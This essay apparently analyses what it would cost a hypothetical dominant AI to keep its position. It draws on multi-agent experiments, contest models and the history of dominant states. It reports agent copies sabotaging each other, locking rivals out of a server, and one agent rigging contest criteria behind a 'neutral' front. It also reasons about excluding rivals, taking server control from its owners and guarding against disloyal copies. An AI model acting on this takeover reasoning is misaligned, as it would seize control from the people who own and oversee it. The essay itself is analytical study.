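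Every model that Anthropic tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents began to sabotage one another and protect their own work with increasingly aggressive methods. They shut down one another's programs, disguised their own and locked one another out of the server.

Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one refused to take part. A truce required all three to agree on a solution, such as some of them standing down. The remaining episodes were never settled.

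| Model | How the 120 episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce, leaving 2% for force, passivity and unsettled episodes together |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most by force or not at all |

The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, left dozens of episodes unresolved after four hours. Most episodes with Mythos 5 were resolved within two hours. In the successful episodes, agents often realised that the others had conflicting orders rather than hostile intentions. They apologised in notes left with the code, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to decide.

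The result suggests that capable agents can avoid a long and wasteful contest, but it doesn't show that they avoid force. In some Mythos 5 episodes, one agent locked out the others, then restored their access and agreed to a truce, so the 98% truce rate includes cases in which an agent had already won. Anthropic warns that agents better at carrying out their plans can also take forceful action sooner, and are not necessarily better at working together.

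Some truces also had a winner. In several episodes the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and let the fastest language take over the program. The agent working in Rust, a language known for its speed, privately expected to win and looked for criteria that would seem neutral. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their orders. Because its rivals had agreed to the contest, the Rust agent gained control of the server without having to guard it, at least for the rest of the episode.

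All three agents were equally capable, so the experiment can't show what a much stronger agent would do with two weak rivals. A truce is attractive when each side can lock out the others. A holder far ahead of its rivals has less to fear from them and might use force without then seeking a truce. The agents were also copies of one model, which may have helped them understand one another even though their orders were incompatible.

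### After a rival is shut out

Revoking a rival's access seems to take far fewer resources than watching the rival, since the dominant AI acts once and the rival stays locked out. Suppose a check uses 1 unit of resources and a rival needs checking in 20% of periods, so watching it uses 0.2 units per period on average. If shutting it out uses 5 units, exclusion uses less in total after 25 periods.

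The saving depends on the rival staying out. If an excluded rival returns in a fraction r of periods, and the holder shuts it out again each time, exclusion costs an average of 5r per period. Watching costs less once r exceeds 4%. A rival that can return under a new name might easily come back more often than that, and the holder would also have to notice each return.

If a new rival arrives every ten periods, shutting each one out costs a steady 0.5 per period for as long as rivals keep coming. If the holder watches them all instead, the cost per period grows by 0.2 with every arrival and passes 0.5 after about 25 periods.

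An excluded rival may also be harder to deter, because it has already lost its access, which is much of what a rival can lose. If F is zero in the inspection model, the required checking rate is 1/d, which is at least 100%. Checking can't discourage such a rival, so the holder has to rely on keeping it locked out. The holder also sees less of a rival it has driven off its servers, and that rival may be gaining strength or finding allies elsewhere.

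The holder then has to guard the system that grants access, because whoever controls it can let a rival back in or lock the holder out. In Anthropic's experiment, an agent that won by force still depended on the people who owned the server, who could have restored the other agents' access at any time. A dominant AI in the same position would have to keep the owners' consent or take control of the server from them. If it took control, the owners would become rivals it had to watch.

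## Coordinating many copies

A dominant AI that watches many servers at once has to run many copies of itself and coordinate them. A lone dominant animal has to do almost nothing like this. When a male baboon guards a female, one brain controls his eyes, legs and teeth. An alpha who relies on allies has to keep them on his side, but they are other animals with their own interests, so this is more like dealing with rivals than coordinating the parts of one agent.

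Copies of an AI can run in different places, have different information and perhaps develop different goals. Coordination overhead is the time, compute and accuracy the AI loses in getting its copies to act as a single agent.

### Links, layers and distance

If any of n agents may need to talk to any other, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible links, or 499,500 for 1,000 agents. If every message goes through one lead, there are 999. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) point out in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* that the larger figure is the number of possible conversations, not actual ones. On most large jobs, most agents have no reason to talk to most of the others.

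Coordinating through a single lead requires few links between copies, but the lead has a lot to read. If 999 helpers each send a report of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the lead receives 999,000 tokens in every round. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a window of 128,000 tokens would hold about an eighth of those reports.

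Large organisations deal with this by adding layers of managers. If each manager handles ten subordinates, 1,000 workers need 100 managers, who need ten managers above them, who need one at the top. In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson argued that such layers limit the size of firms, because some of what the top manager wants gets lost at each handover. If each layer carries out 90% of what the layer above intended, after three handovers the workers carry out 0.9³, or about 73%, of what the top manager intended.

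A simple version of this model shows where a firm would stop growing. Suppose each worker costs 1 unit and would produce 2 units by doing exactly what the person at the top wanted. With L handovers there are 10ᴸ workers. If a share *a* of the top person's intentions survives each handover, the profit before managers' pay is 2(10*a*)ᴸ − 10ᴸ.

| Share surviving each handover | Most profitable number of handovers | Workers |
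|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 100 |
| 90% | 6 | 1 million |
| 95% | 13 | 10 trillion |

Loss of control therefore sets a limit through diminishing returns, but the position of that limit depends greatly on how much control is lost. If copies of an AI misunderstood one another only a little less often than employees do, the limit might be too distant to matter.

Adding layers can also make a group's answers worse. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) analyses trees of agents in which each level takes a majority vote of the level below. Suppose three agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are unrelated. Their majority is right 64.8% of the time, and a majority of three such groups is right about 71.5% of the time. But if a fifth of the votes flip on the way up, the first majority is right only 59% of the time, and each further layer brings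 the answer closer to a coin toss. In groups of three, this decline toward a coin toss occurs when at least one vote in six flips. Copies that make the same mistakes gain less from voting, so they can tolerate fewer flipped votes.

In this theory, layers are useful only because a lead can't read everything. An AI with a larger context window would need fewer layers.

A larger context window would not reduce the delay between distant copies. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message to the far side of the Earth takes at least a tenth of a second, and the reply takes as long again. A chip running at two billion cycles a second completes 400 million cycles during that round trip. Between Earth and Mars, a message takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way. Nerve signals are much slower than light, but in a baboon they travel only a metre or so.

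A copy under attack may not have time to ask for instructions. The AI can let the copy decide alone, but then two copies on different continents may do incompatible things.

### One agent or a team

Whether a team of AI agents does better than one agent depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving teams and single agents the same total budget. In "independent" teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In "centralized" teams, a lead agent divided the work and checked the results. Other teams debated among themselves, with or without a lead.

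Compared with a single agent, teams performed between 80.8% better and 70% worse. Centralized teams did best at financial analysis, where they raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. One agent could study company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations. Independent teams did worst at crafting objects in a Minecraft environment, where success fell from 57% to 17%. Crafting takes a few steps in a fixed order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the stone and crafts the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft, although only the third was necessary.

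Kim and colleagues also estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralized ones. These figures come from the agents' working records and measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, from 53% for a single agent to 54% for centralized teams and 63% for independent ones. Central checking seems to have prevented most of the damage, but a centralized team took about 28 turns of reasoning per task, compared with seven for one agent.

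On the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted, doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number of turns. They conclude that beyond three or four agents, each has too little of the token budget left to reason well. But the budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per task, and a dominant AI could give its copies far more. The experiment is therefore better evidence about coordination when compute is scarce than about a limit on team size.

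The most robust result is that adding agents tended to make performance worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less left to gain and the overhead remained. A more capable AI would therefore have less reason to use a team for any given task, although it might take on harder tasks that justify one.

Wu and colleagues measured the compute used by teams of one to 32 agents building web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest in teams of around eight, but the total for the same job kept rising as the team grew, so smaller teams used fewer tokens overall.

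An AI can avoid all this overhead by giving a job to one copy, but only if that copy can get all the information. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it can't. They divided data equally among two to 100 copies of a model, which had to exchange messages until every copy had the right answer. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one copy could collect the others' results. In the middle group, such as computing a running total, each copy depended mainly on its neighbours. In the hardest, such as sorting a list, any copy might need information from any other.

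The table shows the share of a single agent's success that teams lost. The results are for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The last column gives the success rate of one agent that had all the data.

| Agents | Loss, easiest tasks | Loss, middle tasks | Loss, hardest tasks | One agent's success, hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 49% | 80% |
| 10 | 33% | 70% | 85% | 60% |
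| 50 | 46% | 80% | 100% | 27% |
| 100 | 50% | 62% | 100% | 10% |

The losses are less catastrophic than they look, because the amount of data grew with the team and the single agent got worse too. At 100 agents, a loss of 100% means a fall from 10% to zero.

The agents usually talked to roughly the right partners. Their most common mistake was answering too soon. In one run, an agent consulted 28 of the 100 agents and answered 208 when the right answer was 114. Others received all the data and still combined it wrongly. Replacing messages with shared files did not solve the problem, which suggests that the agents found it easier to share information than to make sense of it. When one agent took charge on the hardest tasks, the team did worse because that agent had too much to process.

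### Better models, smaller losses

The models in that experiment were some way behind the best, and the loss seems to shrink as models improve. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 32 kinds of puzzle designed to be easy for one agent with all the information. They also split the information between two copies of the same model and let them talk. Working in pairs cut the success rate of the weakest models by about half, and the loss was steadily smaller for more capable models. On puzzles that involved satisfying a set of constraints, such as a seating plan, two of the strongest models did better in pairs than alone.

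Many failures came more from poor communication than from poor reasoning. In one puzzle, an agent had to tell its partner where the walls were on a street map. It swapped the rows and columns, its partner never questioned the list, and they agreed on a route around walls that didn't exist. Sun and colleagues instructed the agents to state only known facts, ask for missing ones, combine both views and recheck the answer. These instructions recovered about 38% of the loss (95% confidence interval roughly 24% to 52%).

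A dominant AI might have to run older or smaller versions of itself in some places. When Sun and colleagues paired a strong model with a weak one, the pair's loss was closer to the strong model's than to the average of the two. They tried only three pairs, but the result suggests that a pair need not perform as poorly as its weaker copy.

Groups of four agents improved more abruptly. Anthropic gave each agent some facts that the whole group shared and some that only that agent had. The shared facts favored the wrong choice, but combining the private facts revealed the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so dividing the facts reduced accuracy even in the best groups.

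Building software is harder to coordinate, because each part depends on others that keep changing. Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own machine, and they shared a forum and a code repository. Agents submitted changes to be merged into the main version of the game. Anthropic tracked how many changes each swarm merged and how much its agents worked on the same files.

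The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 submitted 876 changes and Opus 4.6 submitted 980, but they merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

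This is progress in coordination, but every swarm's game was bad, with a baffling interface and a steep learning curve. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste, which more coordination would not necessarily fix. The share of merged changes is a weak measure of success, since a swarm can merge its work smoothly and still build the wrong thing.

Teams have done better where success is easy to check. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, at a computing cost of $20,000. The compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system. A swarm that built a web browser from scratch had a less definite target, and Lin concedes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser fell far short of polished software.

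Searching for security flaws needs even less coordination, because one agent's oversight doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic let 45 agents share a forum, choose where to search and review one another's findings. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while separate agents with assigned places to search found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the group's flaws were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents, and within those areas the two methods found flaws at about the same rate per token. The group's main advantage was that its agents were free to search elsewhere, which did not depend on close teamwork.

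### A thousand agents and one proof

The largest of these teams formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it in a language called Lean so that a computer can check every step. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

Anthropic used dozens of Claude agents, directed by a researcher, to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. The run took 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* mentions several earlier attempts. These failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones and which of those still needed proof.

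*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher in charge. One lead and 999 helpers finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens, and produced a proof a seventh as long.

The agents avoided most of the 499,500 possible conversations by using a shared database. The lead spent the first ten minutes setting up tables for tasks, plans, notes and finished work, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа*, 2026). It then assigned 16 or 17 helpers to each of the 60 statements they had to prove. After 27 minutes the team had proved three. The lead put aside 47 that the helpers thought too hard for the time allowed and moved nearly everyone to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes.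 Later, helpers increasingly created their own subtasks and started them without waiting for the lead.

This looks like a steep fall in coordination overhead, but the two runs differed in too many ways to be sure. The second team used a newer model, which may simply have been better at mathematics. It also started with part of the work and much of the planning already done, because Anthropic supplied 47 lemmas (smaller results that a proof builds on) from the first run, along with the definitions and the list of 60 statements. And output tokens exclude everything the agents read, so the token count could miss much of the overhead, such as reading other agents' notes.

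Mathematics also suits teamwork unusually well. Agents can prove many statements at once, and Lean checks each proof, so one agent can build on another's result without taking it on trust. Few of the tasks involved in holding a dominant position are like this; for example, no program can certify that a copy has judged a rival's intentions correctly.

The run does show that a team of 1,000 can function, far more than the three or four agents under Kim and colleagues' small budgets. The team needed suitable equipment as well as a suitable task. When Anthropic put teams of 100 on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Each agent in the team of 1,000 had its own virtual machine.

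Even here, one part of the proof determined how long the whole took. The team had finished almost everything else but still hadn't proved the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, and one agent had put the chance of completing it below 1%. The lead assigned about 750 helpers to it. They broke it into 2,418 subtasks, some of them ten levels deep, and proved it after 28.4 hours, and the whole proof was ready 18 minutes later.

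Adding copies can speed up a job only so much, because some steps have to wait for others. If such steps make up 5% of a job, 100 copies can finish it at most 16.8 times as fast as one copy, and 1,000 copies at most 19.6 times as fast, even if coordination takes no time. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. A dominant AI would gain little from assigning the last 900 copies to such a job, and would do better to use them elsewhere.

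### Whether copies would stay loyal

Employers supervise their staff partly because employees have aims of their own. Copies of one AI might share the same aims and so not need such supervision. Carl Shulman made this point in 2010 about emulations, which are hypothetical software copies of human brains. He argued that competition would favor "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) similarly describes clans of copies descended from one person, whose members trust one another more than they trust outsiders.

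If an AI's copies don't mind being deleted, they have no careers to protect and no reason to hide their failures. A dominant AI would then have a large advantage over a human ruler, who has to worry about ambitious generals. Much of the loss that Williamson described in firms would disappear, although honest misunderstandings would remain.

The argument depends on what the copies want. If they all want the same state of the world, they have no reason to fight over it. But two copies with identical values can still be rivals if each wants to keep itself running or finish its own assignment, because "my assignment" means something different for each. The copies that fought over Anthropic's server were in this position. In another Anthropic experiment, agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The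 agents could talk to one another, yet they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

Copies may also fail to help one another even when instructed to. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game in which ten copies of a model each needed information that others held. Sending it was free, and every copy had instructions to maximize the group's total revenue. Perfect cooperation would have completed about 204 tasks. Copies of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of that number, while copies of the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. The best of the eight models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 79%.

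To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could do the tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached only 15%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 was withholding information. They may be right, but o3-mini fell to 17% in the same test, although it had answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game. It may have received more automatic requests than it could handle. However, a small bonus for sharing improved the results of the models that withheld information, which is easier to explain if they had been unwilling to share rather than unable.

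Across the eight models, general capability and cooperation were almost unrelated. Eight is too few to rule out a link, and all of these models are much older than the one that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. The result is compatible with Sun and colleagues' finding that stronger models lose less in pairs, because neither partner in their puzzles could succeed without the other, so both had a reason to share. In Yadav's game, a copy lost nothing by ignoring a request. Greater capability may make copies better at combining what they know without making them more likely to share it.

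Copies that start out loyal could also drift apart. The weights of today's language models normally stay fixed during use, so copies differ mainly in their instructions and in what they have read and done. An owner can inspect or erase that record. An AI that kept learning by changing its weights would be harder to check, because nobody can yet reliably read a model's aims from its weights.

Even rare drift matters in a large group. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance per month of turning against the others. Among 1,000 copies, the chance that at least one turns in a given month is 63%. If the AI replaces every copy with a fresh one each month, about one copy on average will be disloyal by the time of replacement. If it replaces them once a year, about 12 will be. But each replacement also discards what the old copy learned. Hanson's emulations similarly make short-lived copies for single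 tasks.

Threats would do little to control a disloyal copy. Shulman's copies make good subordinates because they are willing to be deleted, but that willingness would also make deletion a poor deterrent. The AI would have to catch the copy and stop it, as it would a rival with nothing to lose, and the copies doing the checking might have the same blind spots as the disloyal one.

Anthropic used safeguards in the Fermat run rather than relying on the agents' loyalty. The 1,000 agents had no internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions. These safeguards protected Anthropic from the agents, and they don't show that the agents would have betrayed one another. But an AI that was unsure whether it could trust its own copies would need similar safeguards, and would have to use compute on them for as long as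 the copies ran.

A dominant AI could reduce the risk of disloyalty among its copies by giving only a few of them access to anything important. If ten copies held the passwords instead of 1,000, the chance that at least one holder would turn disloyal in a given month would fall from 63% to 1%. The other 990 would have to ask before doing anything important, and a copy on the far side of the Earth would wait at least a fifth of a second for each answer. That delay wouldn't matter for most work, but an AI that had to respond to attacks faster would need to trust its distant copies with more power or control fewer distant places.

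## Whether the costs fall as capability grows

A dominant AI might shed most of these burdens by becoming much more capable. It could find its own flaws sooner, recognise disguised rivals more often and lose less in running its copies. The argument that its upkeep would fall has three premises:

1. What a holder spends to keep its position depends on how evenly matched it is with its rivals.
2. A more capable AI would be less evenly matched with its rivals.
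3. Nothing else that comes with greater capability raises the cost.

If all three are true, upkeep falls as capability grows. In the earlier model of a holder guarding a resource, the cost of guarding fell only because the formula assumed it would, and no rival responded to what the holder did. A fairer test needs a model that includes a rival who responds to the holder.

### A contest between two sides

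Economists often use a model named after Gordon Tullock, in which two sides compete for a prize and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A side that makes three-quarters of the effort wins three times in four, and neither side gets its effort back.

Let the prize be worth V to both sides. The holder makes effort x at a cost of a per unit, and the rival makes effort y at a cost of b per unit. A more capable side has a lower unit cost, because it gets more done with the same compute or money. The holder's expected gain is

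Vx/(x + y) − ax.

The holder adds effort until one more unit would add as much to its costs as to its expected winnings, which happens when Vy/(x + y)² = a. For the rival, the condition is Vx/(x + y)² = b. Dividing one by the other gives ax = by, so the two sides spend the same amount, although the more capable side gets more effort for it. Adding the two conditions gives x + y = V/(a + b). Substituting this back gives what each side spends:

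V·ab/(a + b)².

The holder wins with probability b/(a + b).

| Holder's advantage (b/a) | Spending, as a share of the prize | Chance of winning | Left over on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 22% | 67% | 44% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 91% | 83% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% | 98% |

A rival that is a tenth as efficient as the holder has a poor chance of winning, so it makes little effort, and the holder then needs little effort to stay ahead.

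Only the ratio of a to b affects these percentages. If both unit costs fall by nine-tenths, two equal sides each make ten times the effort and each still spend 25% of the prize. Upkeep therefore depends on the capability gap between the holder and its rivals, not on the holder's absolute capability. Falling compute prices benefit everyone, so on this model they would not reduce the share of the prize that a dominant AI spends on keeping it.

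Extra rivals add little to what the holder spends. A holder with a tenfold advantage spends 8.3% of the prize against one rival and 8.9% against ten, and the figure never passes 9% however many rivals of that strength there are. But in the model, each rival can buy as much effort as it likes at a constant price, so one rival can do nearly as much as ten. If rivals were weak because they had small budgets, ten would be much harder to hold off than one.

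The saving also depends on how much luck affects the outcome. In a more general version of the contest, the chance of winning depends on each side's effort raised to some power. With a power of one-half, extra effort counts for less, and two equal sides each spend 12.5% of the prize. A tenfold advantage reduces this only to 9.1%, and a hundredfold advantage to 4.1%, because the weaker side still has a fair chance and keeps trying.

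Some contests don't reward a lead in this way. Suppose each unit of effort adds a fixed amount to a side's chance of winning, and that amount is larger for the stronger side. The stronger side then puts in more effort as it pulls ahead, until its victory is certain. Effort can therefore rise with capability before it falls, as it did in the model without rivals.

Low spending is also a poor sign of safety. The spending formula gives the same result if a and b swap, so a holder ten times less efficient than its attacker also spends 8.3%. It spends little because defence hardly seems worthwhile, and it wins only 9% of the time. Even a holder with a tenfold advantage loses one contest in 11, so if it has to win every time to keep its position, its chance of surviving ten contests is 39%. With a hundredfold advantage, the chance is just over 90%.

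### The record of dominant states

Dominant states offer a test of the first premise outside a model, because they have no bodies to wear out. If dominance still weakens them, an AI's lack of a body may not protect it much.

In "Equilibrium and Decline", a chapter of *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), the political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that dominance weakens dominant states. In his account, a dominant state expands until further expansion would cost as much as it brought in. After that, the cost of keeping its position tends to rise faster than its ability to pay. Armies, allies and foreign aid draw on the same national income as consumption and investment. Cutting consumption risks unrest, and neglecting defence risks defeat. Cutting investment is easier for a while, but it leaves the state poorer and makes every later choice harder.

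Gilpin's example is the Dutch Republic, which led Europe in finance and industry in the mid-seventeenth century. As its enemies multiplied, it raised land taxes to pay for fleets and armies. The taxes pushed up food prices, workers demanded higher wages, and Dutch goods became less competitive. Britain overtook the Dutch, though they did not grow poorer in absolute terms. Defence was a limiting cost for them, much as it would be for an AI that diverted compute from growth to defence while a rival kept growing.

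The historian Paul Kennedy reached a similar conclusion in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). According to Porter's *Was Paul Kennedy Right?* (2015), Kennedy thought every great power has to keep its military power and commitments in balance with its economic base. Kennedy called failing at this "imperial overstretch", and he thought the United States was at risk of it.

Then the Soviet Union collapsed, and the United States had no equal. Many scholars expected new great powers to appear soon and restore a balance. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that a world with one great power would be durable and peaceful. The American lead was so large that no other state could expect to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, so none would start one.

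This closely resembles the discouraged rival in the contest model, and figures from the time seemed to support it. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) reported in *American Primacy in Perspective* that the United States was about to spend more on defence in 2003 than the next 15 to 20 countries combined, while spending only 3.5% of its gross domestic product (GDP). Most other major powers had been cutting their military spending relative to GDP since 1995. Kennedy himself remarked that "being the world's single superpower on the cheap is astonishing".

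The contest model doesn't fit these figures exactly. In the model, a single rival spends as much as the holder, but here the holder far outspent everyone. A difference in motivation could explain this. Dari-Mattiacci (2013) examines contests in which the two sides differ in how much they value the prize, as well as in strength and bargaining power. Each side spends the same share of what the prize is worth to it, so a holder that values the prize ten times as much as its rival does spends ten times as much. The United States may have valued keeping its position more than anyone else valued taking it away. Or much of its military budget may have been spent on things other than keeping rivals down.

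Brooks and Wohlforth also give reasons for American security that have little to do with the size of the lead. The United States has oceans on two sides and weak, friendly neighbours on the other two. China, Russia, Japan and Germany are near one another, so any of them that armed itself heavily would frighten the others first. Challengers would also have to build an alliance while the United States watched. An AI's rivals might distrust one another too, but the AI would not have oceans to protect it.

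Brooks and Wohlforth add that no group of weaker states has ever joined to topple a power that was already dominant. They also think no earlier state was as dominant as the United States, which leaves hardly any cases in which weaker states could have done this.

Nineteenth-century Britain also seems to have kept a large lead cheaply. Gilpin quotes an estimate by Harold and Margaret Sprout that Britain's military spending in the 1860s, when it policed a worldwide empire, was between 1% and 2% of America's average in the 1950s and early 1960s, after adjusting for prices. Shares of national income would be a better comparison, because the two economies differed so much in size.

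Calling Britain's lead large is also questionable. Brooks and Wohlforth, who argue that America's later dominance was greater, point out that France and Russia both outspent Britain even at its height, and that the American economy was about as large as Britain's by the early 1870s. Britain was far ahead in trade and at sea, while its rivals put much of their effort into armies. Its position may have been cheap to hold because few others were competing for it.

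### Wars with weak states and quieter resistance

The large American lead didn't bring peace. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011/12), counts the United States as at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War, or 59%. From 1816 to 1945, when there were several great powers, they spent an average of 18% of their years at war. The two Cold War superpowers spent 16%.

Monteiro agrees with Wohlforth that major powers avoid fighting a state so far ahead of them, but he attributes the wars to conflicts with weaker states. During the Cold War, a small state in a dispute with one superpower could seek protection from the other. With only one great power left, a small state that distrusts it has no such protector, and may arm itself or test how much it can get away with. The dominant state tries to stop it, and the two end up fighting. A larger gap can therefore lead to fewer contests with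 strong rivals but more with weak ones.

The evidence is thin, since it comes from one country and four wars, and Monteiro himself considers the period too short for a proper test. The United States chose to fight these wars, and it might have stayed out of some of them without losing its position. But Monteiro thinks the costs of such wars build up and may eventually lead a dominant state to withdraw from parts of the world. If so, the costs would limit that state even when no rival was close to matching it.

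Other critics doubt that rivals had given up. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne argues that Wohlforth's side wrongly took the lack of a new great power as evidence that states had stopped opposing American dominance. Second-tier states could still be working against it in less obvious ways that would end it later. A reply to Brooks and Wohlforth published by the Cato Institute in 2023 describes a United States fully occupied with China, despite a defence budget approaching $1 trillion. In 2002, Brooks and Wohlforth had cited a Chinese intelligence forecast that China would have between a third and a half of America's capabilities by 2020, and had taken it as a sign of how secure the American position was.

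The two camps agree about the first premise more than they seem to. Gilpin also thinks that domination becomes costlier as the dominant state's superiority shrinks, as the contest model predicts. Unlike Wohlforth, he expects that superiority to shrink, so the main dispute is over the spread of capability to rivals.

But Gilpin describes some costs that would grow even if the gap stayed the same. When a dominant state keeps order, other states benefit whether or not they contribute, so it ends up paying more than its share. Athens made this complaint about its allies against Persia, and Britain made it about its American colonies. People in a rich society also want to consume more, which leaves less for everything else. An AI might not want luxuries, but if it kept order among many other agents, it could easily end up supplying the resources for protection they all enjoyed.

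### Whether rivals would keep up

A more capable AI is further ahead only if its rivals don't improve as fast. Historically, dominant powers have usually found such a lead hard to keep. New technology is expensive to create, but Gilpin argues that it usually spreads fairly easily once it exists, and that attempts to keep it from opponents fail in the long run. Germanic tribes learned Roman military skills, and Mongol horsemen acquired Chinese metalworking. Dominant powers often spread their own technology by trading with their neighbours or teaching the people they rule. Gilpin thinks America's dominance eroded faster than Britain's partly because its technology spread faster.

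AI can spread in all of these ways and in some new ones. A rival can steal a model's weights, or it can train its own model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. A holder that sells access to its model therefore also gives rivals a source of training data. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. As of late 2026, the best of these open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones.

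Whether a gap of a few months is large or small depends on how fast the field is moving. Suppose the holder's costs fall by a constant factor each year and its rival reaches the same costs after a delay. The contest model then gives the holder's spending as a share of the prize.

| Yearly fall in costs | Rival 3 months behind | Rival 6 months behind | Rival 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 25% | 24% | 22% |
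| 13-fold | 23% | 17% | 6.6% |
| 100-fold | 18% | 8.3% | 1% |

The middle row uses the average rate of decline that Roodman and Bye found in the price of a fixed test score. At that rate, a rival six months behind has about 3.6 times the holder's costs, and the holder spends only a third less than it would against an equal. Test prices are a rough guide to ability in a struggle between AIs, and a rival can make up for higher costs by wanting the prize more. Still, a lead of a few months does not look like enough to make upkeep trivial unless progress becomes much faster.

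Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Capability would then grow faster and faster, and even a small lead could soon become decisive. In the table, the leader would move down the column while its rival stayed the same number of months behind.

Growth that eventually slows would have the opposite effect. Gilpin describes a leading economy's growth as S-shaped: slow at first, then rapid, then slow again as the returns from its innovations run out. Latecomers can copy what the leader had to invent, and they catch up once its growth slows. If AI capability levelled off near a physical or mathematical ceiling, a rival a year behind would end up nearly equal to the holder. A temporary lead would permanently reduce the holder's upkeep only if the holder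 used that time to shut its rivals out.

A rival that copies a technology also needs the means to use it. Gilpin notes that the medieval Muslim empires never widely adopted artillery, and that modern weapons require advanced industry. A stolen model likewise needs chips and electricity, which are both scarce. A dominant AI that controlled most of the compute could stay ahead of rivals that had copied its weights. But it would then be protecting its lead in compute rather than in intelligence, and it would have to guard the factories and power stations that lead depended on.

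### Smarter animals do not always win

Even a clear lead in intelligence may help less in a contest than the argument assumes. People often compare a very capable AI's relationship with humans to humans' relationship with chimpanzees. The essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that this is a single case. Chimpanzees also live alongside lions and leopards, which often kill them despite presumably being less intelligent. There seems to be no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in a place controls it or is safe from the others.

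The essay's explanation is that humans crossed a threshold that other animals did not. Several readers who replied think the threshold was culture, meaning the ability to build up knowledge over generations. Humans had no farms, cities or writing for most of their existence, and their power over other species came late and quickly. Others suggest that weapons or stored food made the difference. If either view is right, a modest lead in intelligence might do little for an AI until it passed a threshold of its own.

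Nobody knows whether there is another threshold above human ability. One argument is that there isn't, because a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, and humans already do, so an AI could only do it faster. Others reply that an AI could copy itself in minutes, pass on everything it had learned and be an expert in every field at once. These are large advantages over people, and speed alone could be decisive if an AI accumulated a century of knowledge in a year. But if a dominant AI's rivals were also AIs, they would have the same advantages, so it could not count on these to widen its lead.

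### More to guard

The third premise is that greater capability brings no new costs. The obvious counterexample is that a more capable AI would probably hold more, which would give rivals reason to fight harder for it.

In the contest model, spending grows in proportion to the prize if the capability gap stays the same. Suppose instead that an AI's holdings grow as fast as its advantage over its rival. With equal capability, it spends a quarter of the original prize. With a tenfold advantage and ten times as much to protect, it spends 83% of the original prize, and with a hundredfold advantage it spends 98%. Its spending never exceeds the original prize, and at a hundredfold advantage that spending is under 1% of what it holds.

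Upkeep can thus require more electricity and chips while becoming trivial to the holder. This answers one version of the objection, but not the version in which protecting one holding makes it harder to protect the next. That might happen to an AI if the copies guarding its holdings shared a network or a limited supply of chips.

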